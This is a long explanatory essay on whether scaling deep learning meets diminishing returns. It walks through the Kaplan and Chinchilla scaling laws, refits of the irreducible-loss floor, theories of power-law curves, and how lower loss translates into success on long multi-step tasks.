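# The ML exhaustion problem: does scaling up deep learning run into diminishing returns?

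## Parameters, data, computation, and four meanings of "diminishing returns"

Deep learning is a method of building artificial intelligence (AI) from neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. For about a decade, developers have improved these systems mainly by scaling them up, which means training larger networks on more data using more computation. The exhaustion problem is the possibility that each further increase in scale improves these systems less, until progress stalls. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, are the best-known critics who argue that this is happening. People on both sides use the phrase "diminishing returns" for at least four different claims, and hardly anyone disputes one of them.

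Telling the claims apart requires some terms. Most of them come from work on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because researchers have measured scaling most closely in these models.

### What developers scale up

Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, and N is how many there are. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion, about 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of tokens in training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues counted 1.4 tokens per word in the web text they used.

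Computation, or C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it as C ≈ 6ND. To predict one token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, which brings the total to 6N per training token.

GPT-3 can be used to check the formula. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) puts its training computation at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Each petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is about 3.1 × 10²³. Dividing that by six times GPT-3's 175 billion parameters gives about 300 billion training tokens. The formula also shows that scale is expensive because a developer who doubles both the parameters and the data needs four times the computation.

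Training has several stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters to make the true token more likely. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Later stages include reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer rewards the model for good results, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. Developers then add a harness, software that lets the model use tools and carry out long tasks. According to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

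A trained model also uses computation to produce each answer. This inference computation increases when the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at one problem. A developer can therefore have trouble with one kind of scaling while another still improves results.

### How they measure the result

The standard measure of pretraining is the loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each true next word, so lower is better. Suppose a model reads "I really like" and gives the true next word, "chocolate", a probability of 0.5, then gives the true word after that a probability of 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69 and 0.22, so the loss over the two words is 0.46. A true word given a probability of 1 has a loss of zero, while one given a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Researchers measure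 loss on text kept out of training, so that a model cannot do well by memorising.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a common measure for AI developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the idea but points out that loss covers only pretraining. Loss also depends on how developers split text into tokens and on other choices that vary between them, so the difference between a loss of 1.9 at one company and 2.0 at another may be meaningless.

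Users care about what a model can do, which developers measure with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that are scored. A benchmark becomes less informative as models approach its maximum score, as happened with MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, little better than the 25% expected from random guessing, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answers every question correctly cannot score much above 93%. Scores after GPT-4 were so close to this limit that their apparent plateau does not show whether the models were still improving.

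### The case for scaling

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) based his argument for scale on seventy years of AI research. He argued that researchers kept building human knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped at first and then stalled. General methods that could use ever more computation overtook these programs as computation got exponentially cheaper. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997. Search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go some twenty years later, and statistical methods displaced hand-built knowledge of words and phonemes in speech recognition. The scaling hypothesis extends this historical pattern to intelligence itself. As Gwern states it in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale, so networks will grow more intelligent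 as computation grows. His main evidence was GPT-3, which could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt even though its design was already old and it was trained only to predict the next token.

Sutton's essay does not specifically endorse language models, and by the time of his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Richard Sutton* (2025), he considered them a dead end. As the host reconstructs his view, these models cannot learn on the job, so a new architecture will be necessary however far developers scale the present one. According to a 2026 rereading of the essay on the economics site Econlib, scaling has worked, but no known law of nature guarantees that it will keep working, and its efficiency still depends on human ideas about how to design and train models.

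### Four claims under one phrase

In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that a new OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, had missed the company's performance goals, and that three leading AI companies were seeing diminishing returns. The economist Scott Sumner connected the report to a doubt he had long voiced. He wrote that someone who had absorbed ten well-chosen economics books would probably not know even twice as much after reading a hundred more. Gwern replied in the comments on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* that people in AI already knew this in detail. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," he wrote, and developers had used the measured rate to design their models. The reports mattered because they hinted at something worse than the predicted slowdown. Sumner conceded that he might have been right about the pace of progress "but perhaps for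 the wrong reason".

Sumner's books illustrate *diminishing along the curve*. The curve is a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, data or computation. It is usually a power law, under which multiplying the resource by a fixed factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Suppose that ten times the computation cuts the loss by 10%, which is close to what Kaplan and colleagues found. A model with a loss of 3.00 then improves as follows:

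| Computation | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | |
| 10 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 2.43 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.19 | 0.24 |

Going from 1 unit of computation to 10 reduces the loss more than going from 100 to 1,000. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord finds the same pattern in the published curves, where halving the loss took about a million times as much computation. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times as much computation as the model before. Ord calls this "poor but predictable scaling". He explains that investors paid for it anyway because big companies could still afford runs thousands of times larger than any before, and because a model's economic value may rise much faster than its loss falls.

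Economics textbooks use "diminishing returns" more narrowly, for the shrinking gains from adding more of one input while another stays fixed. Kaplan and colleagues also observed this pattern when parameters grew but data did not, or the reverse. Increasing both together addresses the problem, so a stall of this kind suggests an unbalanced training run, unless the scarce input cannot be increased.

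A *shortfall from the curve* is a result worse than the scaling law predicted. Gwern argues in a short note, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, that this is what the phrase really means when people use it about scaling. He had used it that way himself in 2020, when he wrote that GPT-3 "did not run into diminishing or negative returns", although its loss followed a power law. This is the contested claim, and it is hard to establish from outside a laboratory. In his Econlib comment Gwern went through what the rumours of 2024 might mean:

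- Training might have broken down.
- Training might have gone normally and still produced a worse predictor of text than the power law forecast, which is the shortfall proper.
- The new models might have had only ten times GPT-4's computation, where earlier generations had jumped by something like a hundred. Modest gains are then exactly what the curve predicts.
- Prediction might have improved on schedule while benchmark scores stood still.
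- Benchmark scores might have risen while users shrugged.

The loss may also be *nearing its floor*. Text is partly unpredictable. After the words "the coin came up", even a perfect predictor can only assign heads and tails a probability of one half each, so its loss on the next word is always 0.69. The average of such unavoidable losses over all text is the floor, or irreducible loss. Scale can shrink only the remainder, the reducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no leveling off in their measurements, but they held that the floor must eventually cause it. They also imagined adding a random string of tokens to every passage in the dataset. This would raise the loss by a constant amount that no model could remove, and the distance from the floor would become the meaningful number. Even a small fall in that distance might represent a large gain in ability.

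A power law with no term for the floor eventually predicts a loss lower than any model can achieve. Even a model that is learning as well as possible will then appear to fall short of the prediction.

The remaining possibility is *loss without skill*, in which prediction keeps improving without making the model more useful. Kaplan and colleagues asked in 2020 whether lower loss would lead to better performance on real language tasks, and they suspected that smooth progress in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, forecasts successors that produce reasoning-like text more readily without being "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or really even GPT-2, was not. MMLU scores doubled between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which is evidence against that forecast, though a multiple-choice test is a limited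 measure of ability.

Models can also become more capable while their loss stays the same. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. He compared those whose base models had the same loss, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Their scores rose about 52% as fast as scores at the frontier of such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Much of the improvement therefore came from something other than better text prediction.

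### What would count as exhaustion

A power law alone does not imply exhaustion, meaning a lasting plateau. Each of the other three claims could amount to exhaustion under some conditions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Would it amount to exhaustion? | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing along the curve | No, as long as resources can keep multiplying | The steepness of the fitted curve; forecasts of spending, chips and data |
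| Shortfall from the curve | Yes, if it recurs at several developers and better data or methods do not cure it | A prediction made before training, and the loss at a known N, D and C |
| Nearing the floor | Yes, for that kind of data; other data may have more to teach | An estimate of how unpredictable the data is |
| Loss without skill | Yes, for pretraining as a route to useful systems | Loss and task scores for the same models, with comparable later training |

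Evidence of progress over time is easily mistaken for evidence about scaling. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models on held-out code from its own software. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, so loss on this data is not currently at a plateau. But OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it does not show whether the models are on, above or below a scaling curve. The faster fall could come from much more computation or from better use of it, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis.

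The chart is an equally poor guide to skill. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

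## How a model's prediction error falls as scale grows

Researchers find a scaling law by training many models of different sizes, recording the loss of each, and fitting a formula to the results. They then use the formula to predict the loss of models that nobody has trained. Any claim that a new model has a higher loss than predicted therefore depends on how researchers fitted the formula and how far beyond the data it holds.

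### From data to parameters and computation

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, credit Cortes and colleagues with describing a neural network's error in 1994 as a power law in the amount of training data, plus a constant. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested the idea much more widely at Baidu, using about 50 years of processor time. They took leading models for four tasks, cut each training set into portions that roughly doubled in size, and searched for the best model size for each portion. The best model's error fell as a power law in all four tasks, but the exponent, which sets how steep the curve is, differed greatly between them. The last two columns below are calculated from the exponents.

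| Task | Exponent | Fall in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Machine translation | 0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.0656 | 14% | 39,000 times |

Error fell by far the most slowly in language modelling, though the comparison is rough because the tasks use different measures of error. Statistical theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the exponents they measured were so much lower.

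Better methods did not make the curves steeper. Two quite different network designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and a different training algorithm lowered the loss of character-level models by about 5% at every scale. A better method therefore has an effect like a one-time increase in data, after which returns diminish at the same rate as before.

Error did not reach its floor on any of the real tasks, though some results looked like plateaus. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million parameters kept improving until around 860 hours. The smaller model had run out of capacity, but a larger one could still learn from more data. On the largest training sets, the error of word-prediction models drifted above the curve, and the researchers closed much of the gap by adjusting the training settings.

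Kaplan and colleagues extended the method to parameters and computation in 2020. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind the GPT models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a separate law for each resource, for cases where the other resources did not hold the model back:

- Parameters: L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
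- Data: L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- Computation, in petaflop/s-days: L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Doubling the data multiplies it by 0.94, and doubling the computation by 0.97. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

None of these formulas includes a floor, so they must fail at some scale, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated where. They allocated most additional computation to larger models, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as about C^0.27. Under their data law, a dataset growing that slowly lets the loss fall only as about C^−0.03, while their computation law has it falling faster, as C^−0.05. The two curves cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7. Beyond that point,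 the computation law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives an estimate of the crossing that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The paper also suggests that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the lowest possible error. GPT-3 appeared four months later and used more than a third of the computation at the predicted breakdown.

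### What Chinchilla corrected

Developers followed the recipe. By early 2022 they had built models with up to 530 billion parameters, but most of these models had still trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this balance was wrong. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance in three ways:

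- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of computation.
- They set nine computation budgets, varied the model size within each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss.
- They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the models.

The three methods gave a best model size that grew with computation, C, as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, compared with C^0.73 for Kaplan and colleagues. With ten times the computation, Kaplan's recipe makes the model 5.5 times as large and uses 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann's increases both roughly threefold. The second method gave similar results on another collection of web text and on computer code.

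Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and a model ends up worse if the run stops before the rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so the losses they measured partway through long runs were higher than the losses of runs planned to end at those points. This made training on less data look less effective than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this error is one reason the recipe favoured larger models.

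Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. The best achievable loss does not follow a perfectly straight line even on logarithmic axes, so very small models give a different balance between model size and data than larger ones do. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement in 2024 to further causes, including how to count parameters, how long to warm up the learning rate, and how to tune models of different sizes.

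To test their recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large mixed collection, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%. Because Chinchilla trained on over four times as much text, it was more likely to have already seen some of the text used to test prediction, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on results like MMLU.

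The correction also removed most of the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found in their laws. If data grows as C^0.5, the loss can fall as C^−0.048 under their data law, almost as fast as their computation law predicts.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is best only for minimising the loss at a fixed training budget. Many developers train smaller models on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run.

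### The formula and a worked example

The formula from Hoffmann's third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the floor. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of data. The two together make up the reducible loss.

For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10¹⁰. Raising it to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the parameter term is 406.4 / 4,870, or 0.083. D is 1.4 × 10¹². Raising it to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the data term is 410.7 / 2,520, or 0.163. Adding both terms to the floor gives a loss of 1.94. Increasing the parameters tenfold divides the parameter term by 10^0.34, or 2.19, and increasing the tokens tenfold divides the data term by 10^0.28, or 1.91.

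| Parameters | Tokens | Computation (6ND) | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Each row takes a hundred times the computation of the row above. The first step lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by only 0.06, so a chart of the total loss seems to flatten. But the reducible loss halves at each step, from 0.247 to 0.124 to 0.062, so the rate of learning has not changed.

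The formula's derivative with respect to N is −αA/N^(α+1), so when a model is ten times as large, one more parameter lowers the loss by about 1/22 as much. Doubling the parameters always removes 21% of the parameter term, and doubling the tokens removes 18% of the data term. But more parameters never reduce the data term. With 300 billion tokens, the data term is 0.25, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's. If developers had kept enlarging their models without adding training text, they would have caused a plateau themselves.

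To find the best balance for a budget C, substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The result is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. The condition also keeps the parameter and data terms in a fixed proportion as the budget grows. Solving it gives N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula makes both terms shrink at the same rate, so

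L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With Hoffmann's constants, the exponent is 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154. Using ten times the computation removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 90 times the computation.

This exponent is three times as large as Kaplan's 0.050, but the reducible loss is only 13% of Chinchilla's total. Using ten times Chinchilla's computation would therefore lower the total loss by about 4%. Kaplan's law, which has no floor, predicts an 11% drop from a tenfold increase at any scale. The difference comes only from leaving out the floor, though it would look like a shortfall to anyone expecting 11%.

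### A refit that moved the floor

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the constants by reconstructing 245 of the training runs from a figure in Hoffmann's paper, reading each dot's position and colour. They set aside five runs that had very little data for their size, and fitted the same formula to the other 240:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

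The published constants looked suspicious. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the exponent for model size as between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their constants also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although they trained Chinchilla with 20, a ratio their other two methods supported.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. Hoffmann's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in their paper, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. Hoffmann's team confirmed this.

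The refit supports Chinchilla's recipe. It gives a best ratio of about 20, and under its constants, doubling Chinchilla's parameters or doubling its tokens would lower the loss by the same 0.017. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) likewise found that the recommended balance holds up when the analysis is perturbed. The floor is much less certain. Putting each set of constants through the worked example gives these losses:

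| Fit | Floor | β | Chinchilla | 100 times the computation | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.82 | 0.37 | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.85 |
| The same with the five unusual runs | 1.89 | 0.45 | 2.01 | 1.94 | 1.91 |

The runs barely distinguish a higher floor with a steeper data curve from a lower floor with a shallower one. The figure's colour scale stops at a loss of 2, so all these floors are below any loss that Hoffmann and colleagues measured. Five of the 245 runs are enough to move the estimated floor by 0.07.

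Suppose a developer trains the model with 700 billion parameters and measures a loss of 1.89. This matches the forecast from the refit, but it is 0.08 higher than the forecast from the published constants, a gap of more than half the improvement that the developer expected over Chinchilla. Reports of a shortfall therefore mean little unless they include the curve that the developer used.

### Why the curve might be a power law

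Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory behind their laws, and that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. Researchers have since proposed several explanations. Two of the best known start from the structure of the data, but they imply different things about how the curve ends.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the number of independent ways in which the data varies, once everything irrelevant to the prediction is ignored. They call this the intrinsic dimension, d. Imagine that a network with N parameters divides the space of possible inputs into N small cells and makes a simple straight-line approximation inside each one. If the cells have sides of length s, then N = s^−d. The approximation is off by an amount proportional to s², and the loss grows with the square of that, s⁴. Replacing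 s with N^(−1/d) gives

L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the width of the cells cuts the reducible loss to a sixteenth, but it takes 2^d times as many parameters, where d is the number of dimensions along which the data varies. That is 16 times as many if d is 4 and about 10¹⁵ times as many if d is 50, so the loss falls more slowly with scale when the data varies in more ways.

The theory worked well when Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks whose inputs had a known dimension, but it worked less well on language. An exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but they measured at least 90 inside GPT-type models. They expected the measured dimension to be somewhat higher, because real data may have a simple structure that makes it easier to learn than its dimension suggests. The theory therefore gives only a lower limit on the exponent for language. *Explaining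 Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) also traces the exponents to the intrinsic dimension, under the conditions closest to how developers train real networks.

If this theory is right, slow returns also last a long time, because the largest model size at which the power law holds grows exponentially with d. The curve ends when the loss reaches the floor, or earlier if the developer runs out of fresh data. Sharma and Kaplan also suggest that the data might have extra dimensions so thin that only very large models can detect them. Past a certain size, a model could improve only by learning those dimensions too, which would raise d and shrink the exponent. The curve would then become shallower while the loss was still well above the floor.

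*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains the same curve by supposing that a model learns separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. If the model needs the k-th most common skill with probability proportional to k^−(α+1), and learns the most common skills first, then its reducible loss after n skills comes from the rarer skills it still lacks. Their probabilities add up to a total proportional to n^−α. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the reducible loss follows a power law in N.

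Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks to observe the mechanism. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, at a particular scale, but the average loss over all the subtasks fell smoothly. Real language models fit this pattern less closely. The researchers tested seven Pythia models, and the loss of the six smallest followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not fit, and they left it out of the estimate. Predictions of most individual tokens also improved at several scales, as if each depended on many skills.

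The theory assumes that a model must see enough examples of a skill to learn it, so rare skills require a lot of text. It therefore predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the parameter exponent α. Hoffmann's published constants agree, with 0.28 for data and 0.34 for parameters, but the data exponent is larger in Kaplan's laws and in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually predicts too small an exponent for training time as well.

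In this theory, the curve continues as long as there are rarer skills to learn, and the derivation assumes an endless list of them. If the list were finite, a large enough model would learn every skill, and its loss would reach the floor. If rare skills became scarce faster than a power law predicts, the gains from scale would become small sooner, because little reducible loss would be left.

### Bends, and floors that small runs cannot find

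Measured curves do not always stay straight on logarithmic axes. In some experiments, error even rises for a while as scale grows and then falls again. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that allows for such changes:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is the error or score, x is the resource, and a is the limit that y approaches. Each factor in the product adds one bend at x = dᵢ, where the slope changes by cᵢ, and fᵢ sets how sharp the change is. With no bends, the formula is a power law with a floor.

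Caballero and colleagues fitted this formula and four simpler ones to results from small training sets, then compared how well each predicted the results for larger sets. Their formula was the most accurate on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. But for the loss of language models, a power law with a floor was often nearly as good, and once better. Without the floor, the power law's errors were roughly 10 to 20 times as large. This is good evidence that bends matter more for skills than for loss, and that a formula for forecasting loss needs a floor.

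The formula can describe a bend only after the data has reached it. Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp bend at about 415 training examples, where the models began to improve much faster. They could predict the rest of the curve only with results from training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed results from sets of up to 415. A sharp bend far beyond the largest run is therefore unpredictable, whether progress would speed up or stop there.

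A formula can fit existing runs closely and still predict others poorly. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula, which adds separate terms for parameters and data, with one in which the two interact, as in a combined formula of Kaplan's. Both fit one large set of runs almost perfectly, with R² of 0.995 and 0.998. But when extended to other model sizes, Hoffmann's formula had about three times the error of the alternative. On the most distant runs, the two had almost the same error.

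Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models with up to 268 million. The results depended most on tuning, the search for good training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 settings at each scale, no law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but gave poor forecasts, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Careless tuning would therefore raise the losses of the smallest models most and make the curve look too steep. A large model could then fall short of the forecast because the forecast was too optimistic.

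Even the well-tuned laws did not give a reliable estimate of the floor, the level at which error stops falling. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 runs. The fitted curves agreed closely near the data, but their floors varied widely. They conclude that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the curve has visibly begun to level off.

This uncertainty can reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues tested two placements for a Transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the model in a steady range. One design did better at every size they examined. When they extrapolated to larger scales, they found that the other design would eventually overtake it if each had its own error floor, but not if both shared the same floor.

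### Where a plateau would appear

Taken literally, Hoffmann's formula has the loss falling toward the floor without ever reaching a plateau, but each equal reduction takes more computation than the last. Coming within 0.01 of the floor would take about a billion times Chinchilla's computation by the published constants, and about five million times by the refit. Long before that, the total loss would barely fall as computation grew, which would be consistent with the formula.

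A halt well above the floor, by contrast, would break the law. Small runs could not predict a sharp break, nor could they show how much reducible loss remained. Smooth improvement so far makes a halt just beyond the largest run less likely, but it is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger. Only training runs at that scale can settle whether the curve still holds.

The scaling laws also relate loss to parameters, tokens and computation, not to time. Progress can therefore slow even while the laws hold, if developers can no longer multiply those inputs as quickly.

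## How lower prediction error turns into skill

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but users want it to complete particular tasks. The same small drop in loss can greatly improve results on one task and leave results on another unchanged, depending largely on how many steps the model must get right in a row.

### Tasks of many steps

Suppose a task consists of a series of steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t. Setting this equal to one half and solving for t gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

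H = ln 0.5 / ln p

If p is 0.99, H is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. If p is 0.995, H is −0.693 / −0.00501, or about 138 steps. This half-point difference would barely show up on a test of single steps, but the model can now complete tasks twice as long. Once errors are rare, H is close to 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks the model can complete.

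| Success rate per step | Steps completed with 50% success | Steps completed with 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 1 |
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Employers often pay for people's time, so the length of the tasks a model can finish may be a better guide to its economic value than its accuracy on single questions.

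The same arithmetic can also support pessimism. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If p is fixed below 1, the chance of success falls toward zero as the task gets longer, though a lower error rate slows the fall. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Toby Ord summarises a similar model that he fitted to AI agents. It assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task.

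### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the model is equally accurate at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that it never recovers from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning.

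All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A model with constant accuracy would have a 50% chance even if it got only about 95.5% of steps right. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, although four sizes per family are too few to establish a scaling law.

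Accuracy at each step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, the models were still somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but this gap shrank with model size and almost disappeared above 200 billion parameters. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. One possible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes. Earlier errors did not reduce the accuracy of Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

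Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in about 540. Their scores on a test of single steps would be nearly the same, at 99.99% and 99.81%, even though GPT-5 can complete tasks 18 times as long.

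Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real agents can notice and undo mistakes, so they can complete longer tasks than the formula predicts. The steps in real tasks also differ in difficulty. If a task has 99 easy steps and one that the model cannot do, getting better at the easy steps will not let it finish the task.

### Skills that appear suddenly

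*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper collects dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

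A score that stays flat as models grow can still rise at a larger scale. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later did better than chance with about eight times GPT-3's computation and without the design change they had proposed.

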